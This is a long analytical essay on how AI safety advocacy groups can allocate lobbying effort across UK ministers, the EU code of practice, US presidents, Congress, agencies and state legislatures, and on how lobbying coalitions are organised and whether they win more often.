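The study also can't show who influenced AI policy. Many of the 40 proceedings have not produced a regulation, so there is no final text to compare with the comments. The researchers also couldn't tell whether officials read a cited paper or gave it any weight. A company may cite little because its most persuasive information is its own unpublished data, or because its lobbyists have already explained its position in a meeting. If so, a commenter who cites four sources in a short comment could have more influence than one who cites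 ten in a long comment.

A small group can still write good comments. If each comment takes ten staff-days, commenting on all 40 proceedings would take 400 days, almost two years of one person's work. Commenting on only the five most important would take 50 days and leave time to speak with the officials drafting each rule. A survey of former EPA regulators, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that the 115 respondents valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, which safety groups with good researchers can supply.

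### Meetings with British ministers

lgonza and a co-author used the UK's published lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations to count meetings about AI from October 2024 to December 2025. They found at least 530 with the AI industry across all departments. Ministers at the technology department held 314 of these, nearly five a week. ControlAI, which was briefing backbenchers, had about one ministerial meeting in total and none at the technology department.

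According to the same count, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to one in the technology department's meetings on AI. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices combined. These figures don't quite match, because 314 industry meetings and 28 others would give a ratio of about 11 to one. The people who made the count have ties to ControlAI, and they had to decide which meetings were about AI.

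Other counts support the general picture. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* reports that ministers held 90 meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft between July and December 2024. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025) reports that senior officials at the technology department met Google at least eight times in the last quarter of 2024, more than any other company. The published lists leave out informal contact and meetings with ministers' political advisers, so the true totals are probably higher.

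Some meetings had purposes other than weakening regulation. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) reports that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, discussed the digital transformation of the public sector, among other subjects, with OpenAI, and the regulatory landscape and online harms with Meta. Ministers also wanted the companies to invest in Britain and supply the government. Even so, an executive discussing a data centre can easily mention that strict rules would make him reconsider it, and a group that never gets a meeting has no chance to reply. Baroness Jones, a government minister, called the claim that the government listened only to the large technology companies unfair and unfounded.

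The government's October 2026 amendment on AI security incidents shows that industry didn't get its way on everything, despite having much more access than safety groups. But a count of meetings can't show what would have happened if safety groups had attended more of them.

The count will also be harder to repeat, because the government abolished the technology department (DSIT) in 2026. DSIT's page on the government website lists three departments that took over its work. A small group therefore has reason to find out quickly which minister now has the final say on AI. Two or three meetings with that minister's officials, if the group can get them, could be more useful than another twenty with backbenchers.

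### Who wrote the EU code of practice?

European officials gave many more people a formal part in writing their rules for the most capable models. The AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose AI, and a code of practice explains how they can meet them. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society joined the drafting process, which the Commission's AI Office opened in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts, serving as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote three drafts, took comments on each, and published the final code on July 10, 2025, more than two months late.

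Access was much less equal than the number of participants suggests. The developers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants took part through large online meetings and written comments. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two lobbying watchdogs, complained in 2025 that this gave the large technology companies a privileged position. The AI Office could reply that companies must be able to carry out a voluntary code, and that the developers know most about what is feasible. Both points are reasonable, but only the developers could threaten not to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

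Despite this imbalance, the final text included much of what safety groups wanted. If developers of the most capable models sign the safety chapter, they must assess four kinds of risk, including loss of human control over an AI system. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had warned about such risks for years, chaired the working group on reducing them. He and the other chairs had far more control over the wording than any of the thousand participants. Nobody can say what different chairs would have written, but helping a well-qualified expert get one of the thirteen drafting posts was probably a better use of a safety group's time than sending another comment on the third draft.

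### Relying on one president

An advocate who persuades a president can get results much faster than one who works through Congress or an agency's comment process. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans and share the results of safety tests. Congress had passed nothing comparable. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

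The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to turn the reporting requirement into a regulation, but it hadn't issued a final rule when Biden left office. A final rule would have been harder to remove, because the new administration would normally have needed another round of notice and comment to repeal it. The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up inside the Commerce Department, survived, but in June 2025 the department renamed it and gave it a mission with less emphasis on safety.

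A group choosing between an order and a regulation should compare how much longer the regulation would take to make with how much longer it would take to repeal. Suppose a president has 36 months left, and an order would take three months to get while a regulation with the same content would take 18. If a hostile successor cancels the order on the first day, it will have been in force for 33 months. The regulation will have been in force for 18 months by then and will continue until it is repealed, so it provides more protection only if repeal takes over 15 months. If the successor is friendly, the order is better because it starts earlier.

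This makes executive orders look less wasteful, even though they may not last long. The best plan may be to ask for an order first, then start on the regulation immediately, while the president still has enough time to finish it. Safety groups couldn't have been sure in 2023 that Trump would win, but they knew an election was only a year away.

Nvidia took a similar risk by relying on Trump's permission to sell H200 chips to China. The Commerce Department acted on that permission, approving nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 11, 2026, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe. But none of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

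In November, the policy faced several challenges. The New York Times found that some of the approved buyers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. A week after issuing its interim rule on overseas data centres, the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to them. The AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the chip restrictions proposed for the annual defence bill, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and block remote access to them. As a law, it would bind Trump and his successors regardless of their relationship with Nvidia's chief executive.

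Schumer has also promised that Senate Democrats will investigate the administration and Nvidia's leadership. Before hearings in early December, Nvidia was looking for Democratic lobbyists and outside lawyers, and it announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips are. Nvidia can afford to start again with new decision-makers. A safety group that had spent two years getting close to one president's staff would probably have to start again with its same three or four people and almost no contacts in the other party.

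## Is it better to work in one institution or in several at once?

A safety group that relies on one president's staff would be less vulnerable if it also had contacts in Congress, the agencies and a few state capitals, but each new venue requires people who know how it works. Political scientists have studied this choice for decades, and supporters of AI safety laws have faced it since 2024, when they began moving from one state to the next.

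### Taking a dispute to a friendlier venue

Baumgartner and Jones (1993), in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, describe "venue shopping", the search for an institution that will treat a cause more favourably. They observed that a small circle of officials, legislators and companies often controls US policy on an issue because its members agree on what the issue is about. Outsiders can break this control by changing how people see the issue and finding another institution with some authority over it.

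Nuclear power is one of their main cases. In the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress controlled nuclear policy, and both promoted the industry. Opponents later drew attention to the dangers of reactors and took their case to other committees, the courts and state regulators. By the end of the 1970s, Congress had abolished both the commission and the joint committee. Rising construction costs also hurt the industry, so the change of venue doesn't fully explain its decline.

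Industry can follow its critics to a new venue or get there first. *Choosing Battlegrounds* (Holyoke, 2003) found that groups tend to avoid venues where organised opponents are dominant. Whether avoiding those venues helps a small group depends on how many venues its opponents have the resources to contest.

Suppose a safety group can run one full campaign, with a 40% chance of success if industry doesn't oppose it and 10% if industry does. With the same budget, it could run two half-sized campaigns in different states, each with a 25% chance if unopposed and 5% if opposed. If industry can fight in only one state, the single campaign has a 10% chance of success, while the pair has a 29% chance of at least one success. If industry can fight in both, the pair's chance is also about 10%. So spreading out helps against an opponent with limited staff, but the largest AI companies can send lobbyists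 to any state capital.

### Which groups lobby both branches?

Few organisations work on Congress and the executive branch at the same time. Political scientists analysed more than a million quarterly records from US lobbying disclosures filed between 2008 and 2016. Each record covers one registered lobbying operation's work for one client on one issue. About 60% of the records show lobbying of Congress alone, 24% of the executive alone and 16% of both.

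Resources made the largest difference. When the number of lobbyists assigned to an issue was two standard deviations higher on a logarithmic scale, the chance of lobbying both branches was more than 30 percentage points higher. The researchers also found that lobbying one branch made lobbying the other much less likely. Part of this must be because they left out records that named no venue, so anyone in the data who didn't lobby Congress must have lobbied the executive.

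Groups also favoured the branch whose leaders shared their views, though less strongly. When a group's position moved two standard deviations away from Congress's and towards the president's, it became 5.5 percentage points less likely to lobby Congress alone. When different parties controlled the House and the Senate, Congress-only lobbying fell by 2.3 points.

When more Americans named an issue as the country's most important problem, groups with the fewest lobbyists shifted from Congress towards the executive branch by about four points, while those with the most lobbyists shifted towards Congress. Legislators already hear from many people about a prominent issue, so small groups may feel that visiting them no longer achieves much.

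In 2026, AI safety groups had reasons both to focus on one institution and to work in several. AI was getting much more public attention, but the president opposed binding rules and many of the groups' allies were in Congress. The lobbying disclosures don't show which choice works better, because they record where groups lobbied but not whether they won. They also leave out courts, state governments and organisations that spend too little to register, including some of those most similar to AI safety groups.

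### When a law leaves the details to an agency

A group may have to work in two institutions because the first hands part of the decision to the second. Groll and O'Halloran (2025), in *Delegation and Lobbying*, model an industry that lobbies Congress while it writes a law and then the agency that carries it out. The industry first offers contributions that depend on what Congress enacts. Congress sets a default policy and limits how far the agency may depart from it. The agency then learns about conditions Congress couldn't foresee and proposes a rule, which the industry lobbies to weaken.

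Let the strength of regulation run from 0, which the industry wants, to 10. If the agency wants x_A and the limits set by Congress don't bind, the result is

x = x_A − β/(2α),

where β is the burden that industry lobbying places on the agency and α is how costly lobbying is for the industry. Suppose the agency wants 8, β is 8 and α is 2. The result is then 6. If no unforeseen event has changed conditions, the agency proposes 9, more than it wants, because it expects the industry to push the rule down by three points.

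If the burden were four times as heavy, the result would be 0. Officials would start by proposing what the industry wanted, so it wouldn't need to lobby them.

The model also contradicts the common view that legislators should delegate to officials who agree with them. A Congress that wants 6 does best with an agency that wants 8, because an agency that wants 6 ends up at 4. A safety group should therefore care about which agency a bill puts in charge and how well that agency can resist pressure, as well as the bill's duties.

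Groll and O'Halloran include only one interest group, the industry, so their equations don't show what an opposing group could do. But a safety group could presumably reduce the burden of lobbying on the agency by supplying analysis that answers the industry's objections. If it halved β in the example, the result would rise from 6 to 7. The group needs enough money left to do this work after the law passes. A small team can manage that by moving most of its time from the legislature to the agency once the bill is signed.

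### California's two attempts

At the state level, choosing where to pursue a bill has usually meant choosing which governor will decide whether to sign it. California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024 by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the first of four state bills on the most capable models. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode (then called Encode Justice) were its three formal outside sponsors. The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

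Wiener made large concessions before the final votes. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue a company before its model had caused harm. Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered models by their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings. According to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, lobbyists for OpenAI had urged him to veto it. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it had not overridden one in more than forty years.

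Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend an approach, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, partly on their report. Encode and Economic Security Action California, which had also sponsored SB 1047, sponsored the new bill with the Secure AI Project. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Its supporters gave up SB 1047's general duty of care, and later amendments removed independent audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

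The two bills had the same author, much the same backers and the same governor. They differed mainly in their text, and in Newsom's involvement in producing the advice behind the second. A group that had counted legislators would have thought SB 1047 was safe, since it had comfortable majorities, but Newsom's decision was the one that mattered both times. His spokesperson told Politico that no single interest determined his decisions on AI, and the academics' report gives some support to that.

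### New York and Illinois

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Encode also worked on it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul could veto it, and New York governors often use that power to demand changes before signing.

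Hochul signed in December after the sponsors agreed to amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fine for repeated violations to $3 million, and added an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's usual 15 days. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Politico that OpenAI had weakened the law largely by pressing Hochul to match California.

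Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, a bill that added mandatory audits by outside firms to transparency and reporting duties like those in the other two laws. OpenAI endorsed it in May, which surprised Calvin, who had expected the company to ask for a copy of the other two laws without the audits. Politico describes the bill as modelled on those laws, which avoid new legal liability and very large fines, so its supporters had still conceded a good deal compared with SB 1047. Governor JB Pritzker could veto it. By June 6, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) listed Illinois with California and New York as a state with a frontier safety law.

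| Bill | Governor with the final say | Main duties in the bill | What supporters gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Newsom, who vetoed it | Safety plans, shutdown ability, duty of care | A new agency, perjury charges, some lawsuits before harm |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Newsom | Published plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Duty of care, audits |
| RAISE (New York, 2025) | Hochul | Published plans, incident reports within 72 hours, oversight office | Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, larger fines |
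| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Pritzker | Transparency, incident reports, audits | New legal liability |

The campaigns covered three large states, but each depended on a few people. Suppose a group spends half its time in a state on the governor's office and a quarter each on the bill's author and one committee chair. Its effective number of targets there is about 2.7. If it does the same in three states, the number rises to eight, which is still concentrated in a country with more than 7,000 state legislators.

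Some of the work carries over from state to state. Encode had a part in both California bills and the RAISE Act, so its staff could reuse definitions, witnesses and answers to common objections. Industry could reuse earlier work too, and OpenAI used California's law to argue in New York that Hochul should ask for no more than Newsom had. But legislators in Illinois started from the same law and added to it, so a group that takes a bill to a second state can't be sure whether the first state's law will help or hurt its case.

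### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI now has its own plan for the states, which its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, described to Politico in May 2026 as "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would persuade a "critical mass" of large states to pass similar laws, which would serve as a national standard. Lehane said California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate anyway, so the company could influence only what kind of law they passed.

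Developers serve customers in every state, and running a different safety programme for each would be awkward. People in Texas can also read a safety plan published for California. Three states with about a fifth of the US population can therefore affect how a company operates everywhere, as long as their laws are compatible. Lehane said governors were "incredibly important" to the strategy, partly because Newsom and Hochul were sensitive to how a strict law might affect their states' share of the AI economy.

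Lehane modelled the plan on the technology industry's work on data privacy, where lobbyists obtained nearly identical state laws while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to industry, especially because they prevented people from suing over violations. He says OpenAI wants stronger rules this time because government oversight would give the public more confidence in AI. The Illinois audits are some evidence that he means it, though OpenAI would also benefit from settling on a standard before states considered anything stricter.

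By September, OpenAI was expanding its policy team. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) lists a Republican from Georgia to run state policy across the Southeast, a specialist in state cyber defence, and a daughter of Senator Chuck Schumer who had led Amazon's public policy work in New York. The Southeast hire addresses an obvious weakness, because Lehane is a Democrat whose successes so far have been in Democratic states. He expects Republican states to put more emphasis on children's safety.

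Safety groups and OpenAI have ended up with very similar strategies. Both pick a few large states, work closely with the governor, and use each law as a model for the next. They differ over how strict the model should be, and OpenAI can afford to work in more capitals at once. Safety groups probably gain most by focusing on whichever large state is most likely to exceed the existing standard, because a fourth copy of California's law would barely change how developers behave.

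The technology industry doesn't always persuade governors. In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) became law. The rate in Congress is around 1%, though many state bills deal with much narrower matters than catastrophic risk.

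### How Washington could undo the state laws

The federal government could preempt all these state laws. The Senate removed a moratorium on them from a budget bill in July 2025, and a second attempt to pass one through that year's defence bill also failed. The administration then tried to get the same result without Congress.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a policy statement in which it argues that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with a federal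 regulatory scheme.

None of these is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the FTC can cancel a state's law. EPIC has a strong case on the order, because the task force still has to persuade a judge. The FTC's argument is harder to assess until a court rules on it.

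States can still back down before that happens. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14 that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC says the new law drops many important safety and testing requirements. The legislature may have had other reasons, but the outcome resembles Groll and O'Halloran's case in which expecting a costly fight is enough to make one side back down.

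In Utah, Republican State Representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. A House committee approved the bill without dissent, but it got no further after a single letter from the White House. In that letter, sent on February 12 to the Republican leader of the state Senate, the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

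Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary, by 69.5% to 30.5%. He has gained a seat in the chamber where his bill died, and he plans to bring the bill back. His win shows that a Utah Republican could defy the White House on AI and survive a primary, though it doesn't show that Republican voters based their votes on AI.

### From a freeze to a floor

A federal statute could block state regulation of AI, which the executive measures can't do. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026, would have frozen state regulation of AI development for three years. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audit and transparency duties would also have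 expired after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who say many of these duties appear to come from the laws in California, New York and Illinois. State campaigns had therefore supplied much of the text of a federal bill that would have overridden state laws. Software and technology trade groups supported the draft. Labour unions and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the preemption, and the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not serve as a basis for dialogue.

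State legislators also lobbied Congress themselves, a benefit of state work that a count of state laws would not include. On June 16, 203 of them from 42 states (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes how two Massachusetts legislators also raised concerns directly with Trahan, who represents part of their state. A legislator who has spent a year on an AI bill has a personal reason to defend it, and her member of Congress is likely to take her call.

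The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new duties on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are mostly about those three areas, though states could still protect minors and regulate people who use or deploy AI.

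On November 19, Trahan outlined a rewrite of the bill that would turn this ceiling into a floor, letting stronger state laws survive. The state legislators' letter may have contributed to the change. The election may have too, since it gave Democrats the House and reduced her need for Obernolte. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably prefer its own framework to the bipartisan deal.

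| Measure | Date | Effect on state AI laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | December 11, 2025 | Lawsuits; loss of some broadband money | In force, but cannot repeal a state law |
| White House framework | March 20, 2026 | Asks Congress for a light national standard | No legal force |
| FTC policy statement | July 1, 2026 | Claims some state laws already give way | Proposed; authority disputed |
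| FRONTIER Act as introduced | July 23, 2026 | Blocks new duties on developers in three areas | In committee |
| Trahan's redraft | November 19, 2026 | Overrides only weaker state laws | Outline published, no full text |

Working in several states protects a group against losing in one of them, but not against a federal law that overrides them all. Suppose one strong state law is enough to change how developers behave nationally. If a group has an independent 30% chance of getting such a law in each of three states, it has a 66% chance of getting at least one. If there is also a 30% chance that Congress overrides all state laws, the overall chance falls to 46%. Adding a fourth state would raise it to 53%. Cutting the chance of a federal override from 30% to 20% would do the same, and might only require keeping the votes of a few senators.

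Outright preemption is less likely from January, because Democrats will control both chambers and most of them oppose it. Preemption is more likely to come through a compromise in which they accept a ceiling on state rules in exchange for audits or some other rule they want.

### The case for one national standard

Such a compromise could be worth making. A catastrophe caused by an AI system wouldn't stop at a state border, and a federal law would cover every state without needing each governor to sign a bill. Even Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of subjects such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. State legislators also can't give the federal government new powers, and LawAI, a legal research group, argues that it has already had to improvise a response to a frontier AI problem using powers that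 weren't designed for it.

The industry's main argument is that companies face conflicting rules. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, cited online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do so. He also warned that small businesses would find compliance hardest and that some services might leave certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure based on the association's own assumptions.

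These costs matter much more for broad AI laws than for frontier safety laws. The FRONTIER Act covers a handful of very large developers, which can afford to compare three or four state laws. Those laws have also grown more alike so far, partly because OpenAI has worked to align them. Conflicts between their reporting deadlines or definitions would be a nuisance, but a company could usually satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest version.

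A ceiling also stops states from responding to new dangers. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI". Suppose a group rates the present state laws at 4 out of 10 and thinks there is a 40% chance that states will raise the standard to 7 within three years. The expected rating after three years is then 5.2, so a federal law with a ceiling would be worth accepting if the group rated it at 6, but not at 5. The group should therefore assess the federal duties before deciding whether to oppose preemption, and rate them lower if they expire.

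A federal floor would avoid this choice, if Congress could pass one. But industry has less reason to support a floor, since companies would still have to follow stricter state laws. Trump could also veto it. Schruers expects some federal action, but neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expects a comprehensive law within a year. That leaves the states as the main venue for 2027, including the six where Democrats have just taken full control.

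Trahan's outline also doesn't specify who would decide whether a state law is more protective, or how. Suppose the federal law required audits and gave companies 15 days to report incidents, while a state law required reports within 72 hours but no audits. If a court compared the laws as a whole, it might find the state law weaker and strike it down. If it compared them clause by clause, the 72-hour deadline would stay in force alongside the federal audit requirement. Until Trahan releases the full text, a safety group with one good lawyer could propose the clause-by-clause test to her staff.

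## How are lobbying coalitions organised, and do they win more often?

Trahan's staff would probably take that request more seriously if unions, state legislators and child-safety groups were making it too. A lobbying coalition is a group of organisations that agree to press for a shared position. A small group in a coalition can concentrate on a few targets while its partners cover the others, but it has to share decisions with them, and they may want something else. The largest test of a coalition on AI so far came in 2025, when a broad alliance helped stop Congress from suspending state AI laws. Advocates still disagree about whether the same alliance could help pass a law.

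### From a shared letter to a standing body

In the simplest kind of coalition, one organisation writes a letter and others sign it, with no further obligations to each other. NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology officials, published a letter in which state and local governments opposed a ten-year ban on their own AI rules.

*About Coalition Lobbying*, a guide from the American contractors' association SMACNA, describes most coalitions as informal, with no budget or staff of their own. One person or group convenes the others, and each member uses its own people. Members meet regularly, share what they hear and agree who will do what.

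A standing body has permanent staff, leaders and usually dues. The National Association of Attorneys General, for example, sends letters to Congress on behalf of the state attorneys general who agree with them, so it can act without the agreement of every member.

| Form | What a member contributes | What the coalition does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared letter | A signature | Shows wide support quickly | Signatories may do nothing more |
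| Informal coalition | Staff time and information | Divides up targets and agrees on a message | Depends on whoever convenes it |
| Standing body | Dues and some independence | Keeps contacts and expertise between fights | Costs money even when nothing is happening |

Members also play different roles. Hula's *Lobbying Together* (1999) draws on 130 interviews with lobbyists and group leaders in transport, education and civil rights. A broker brings the organisations together and settles their differences, and a few core members do most of the lobbying. Others contribute one skill, such as legal analysis, or only their name. An organisation's role depends partly on how much it cares about the issue and on its reputation among the others.

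A few members can therefore do most of the work in a large coalition. Suppose 130 organisations join, five of them do 90% of the work in equal shares, and the other 125 split the rest. Applying the formula for the effective number of targets to members' shares of the work gives about six effective members.

In *The Logic of Brokerage*, Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues use a survey of roughly 2,000 interest groups to study brokers that work with their opponents as well as their allies. They argue that such a broker can become a lasting insider on many issues, but risks its reputation and may alienate its own members. A safety group that negotiated a bill with OpenAI might learn early what the company would accept, but parents' groups and unions might stop trusting it.

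### Free-riding and the division of targets

A group that wants a law will benefit from its passage whether or not the group helped, so it may leave the lobbying to others. The economist Mancur Olson explained this problem, known as free-riding, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose ten groups each value a law as much as 100 days of staff time, and each day of lobbying raises its chance of passing by half a percentage point. A day of lobbying is then worth five days to the ten groups together but only half a day to the group that does it, so no group will lobby if each considers only its own benefit.

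Now suppose one of the ten groups values the law at 300 days. Each day of lobbying is worth a day and a half to this group, so it will do the work alone while the other nine benefit. Olson therefore expected action from small coalitions, or from those with one or two members who care much more than the rest. He also thought organisations could reward contributors with something others don't get. In a lobbying coalition, this could be a place in meetings with a committee chair or access to the private vote count.

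Advocacy groups also need to show donors what they have done, a motive Olson's example leaves out. This gives them good reason to sign a letter or appear at a press conference, and less reason to spend a week checking how each senator plans to vote. A coalition's broker should probably worry most about who will do this less visible work.

If members do contribute, they can win over many more legislators by dividing up their targets. Suppose six groups each have 60 staff-days, a legislator's chance of becoming a supporter follows the smooth curve used earlier, and each group needs two days to prepare for each legislator it approaches. If all six groups spend five days on each of the same twelve legislators, they win over about ten. If each group instead spends seven and a half days on each of eight different legislators, they approach 48 in total and win over about 20. In this second case,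 the effective number of targets is eight for each group and 48 for the coalition.

The coalition can also choose the best messenger for each legislator. A conservative Southern senator may listen to an evangelical association but not to a union, and a Democrat from an industrial state may do the opposite. Dividing the work this way requires trust, because each group has to tell its partners what it learned in private meetings. A group may also be reluctant to hand its best contact to an organisation that could later oppose it.

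### Do coalitions win more often?

Most interest groups join coalitions, and many belong to several at once. *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants* (Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano, 2025) reviewed 80 articles from 1985 to 2023, of which 41 covered the United States, 25 the European Union and six the United Kingdom. Groups' decisions to join depended mainly on factors such as shared ideology and the issue's prominence. The evidence was mixed on whether coalitions are a "weapon of the weak", since well-resourced groups also join them under some conditions.

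Political institutions also affect how often lobbyists form coalitions. Christine Mahoney interviewed 149 lobbyists working on 47 issues in Washington and Brussels, and found that the Americans were more likely to form them. Members of Congress face re-election, so a sign of wide support may matter more to them than to a Commission official. Hanegraaff and Pritoni (2019) cite Mahoney and a 2012 study of US agency rules by Nelson and Yackee for the idea that a coalition shows policymakers that a large and varied set of interests backs a position.

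Nelson and Yackee found that coalition lobbying was associated with changes to rules, particularly when the participants agreed. Haeder and Yackee, who studied White House review of more than 1,500 regulations, expected agreement to matter in the same way.

The best evidence on Congress comes from Geoffrey Lorenz's research, which he summarised in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. He used public records of which organisations supported or opposed more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, and checked which bills a committee marked up (debated and amended) or sent to the floor. Bills did better when their supporters came from many different industries and causes. Larger coalitions tended to do worse, other things being equal, and contributions from the groups' political action committees made no detectable difference.

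A committee chair can take up only a few bills and prefers those with some chance of becoming law. Lorenz thinks chairs treat a varied coalition as a sign of that chance, because a bill backed by farmers, hospitals and unions probably has support in many districts. The association between varied coalitions and committee consideration was stronger under divided government, which returns in January 2027 when a Democratic Congress faces a Republican president.

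His results don't show that a sponsor could improve a bill's chances by recruiting more kinds of supporters. Organisations may prefer to endorse bills that already look likely to advance, and a moderate bill may attract both varied supporters and a chair willing to advance it. The pattern is still useful to AI safety groups, because twenty of them would count as roughly one interest, so a church association or a nurses' union would add more variety than another safety group.

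Evidence from federal agencies is similar. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) studied comments that organisations co-signed on nearly 350 proposed rules from 2005 to 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions with different types of organisations, but not from coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. Bipartisanship may therefore help less with agency officials than with senators.

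Dwidar's later study, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, examined advocacy for people who face more than one kind of disadvantage. Greater influence was associated with organisational diversity and financial capacity, but not with working in a coalition by itself. Similar, poorly funded groups may therefore gain little by forming a coalition.

Diversity also has drawbacks, since different kinds of organisations take longer to agree. *When Diversity Works* (Wiebke Marie Junk, 2019) examined lobbying on 50 issues in five European countries and found that diverse coalitions did better only when the public was paying attention to the issue. This suggests that a broad AI safety alliance should be more useful in a publicised vote on state laws than in a technical dispute about the definition of a safety incident.

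### The fight over a moratorium on state laws

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. Many members hadn't noticed it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia admitted in June that she had voted for the bill without knowing about the moratorium, and threatened to vote against the bill if the Senate kept it.

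The bill used a procedure called reconciliation, so the Senate could pass it with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. But a reconciliation bill may not contain provisions mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, got around this by tying the moratorium to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. According to Axios, the change backfired, because opponents warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just the $500 million in new money.

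The opponents were an unusual mixture. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among them. According to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers urge Congress to reject AI regulation moratorium*, 260 state legislators from all 50 states (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent) signed a letter. Two state legislators, Brandon Guffey of South Carolina and Liz Larson of South Dakota, led it, but *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* notes that several advocacy groups organised it. These groups acted as brokers in Hula's sense, though the headline did not name them.

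Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* counts more than 130 advocacy groups opposed to the moratorium. CalMatters mentions the Teamsters union, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Megan Garcia, a mother who had sued a chatbot company over her son's death, also wrote to lawmakers.

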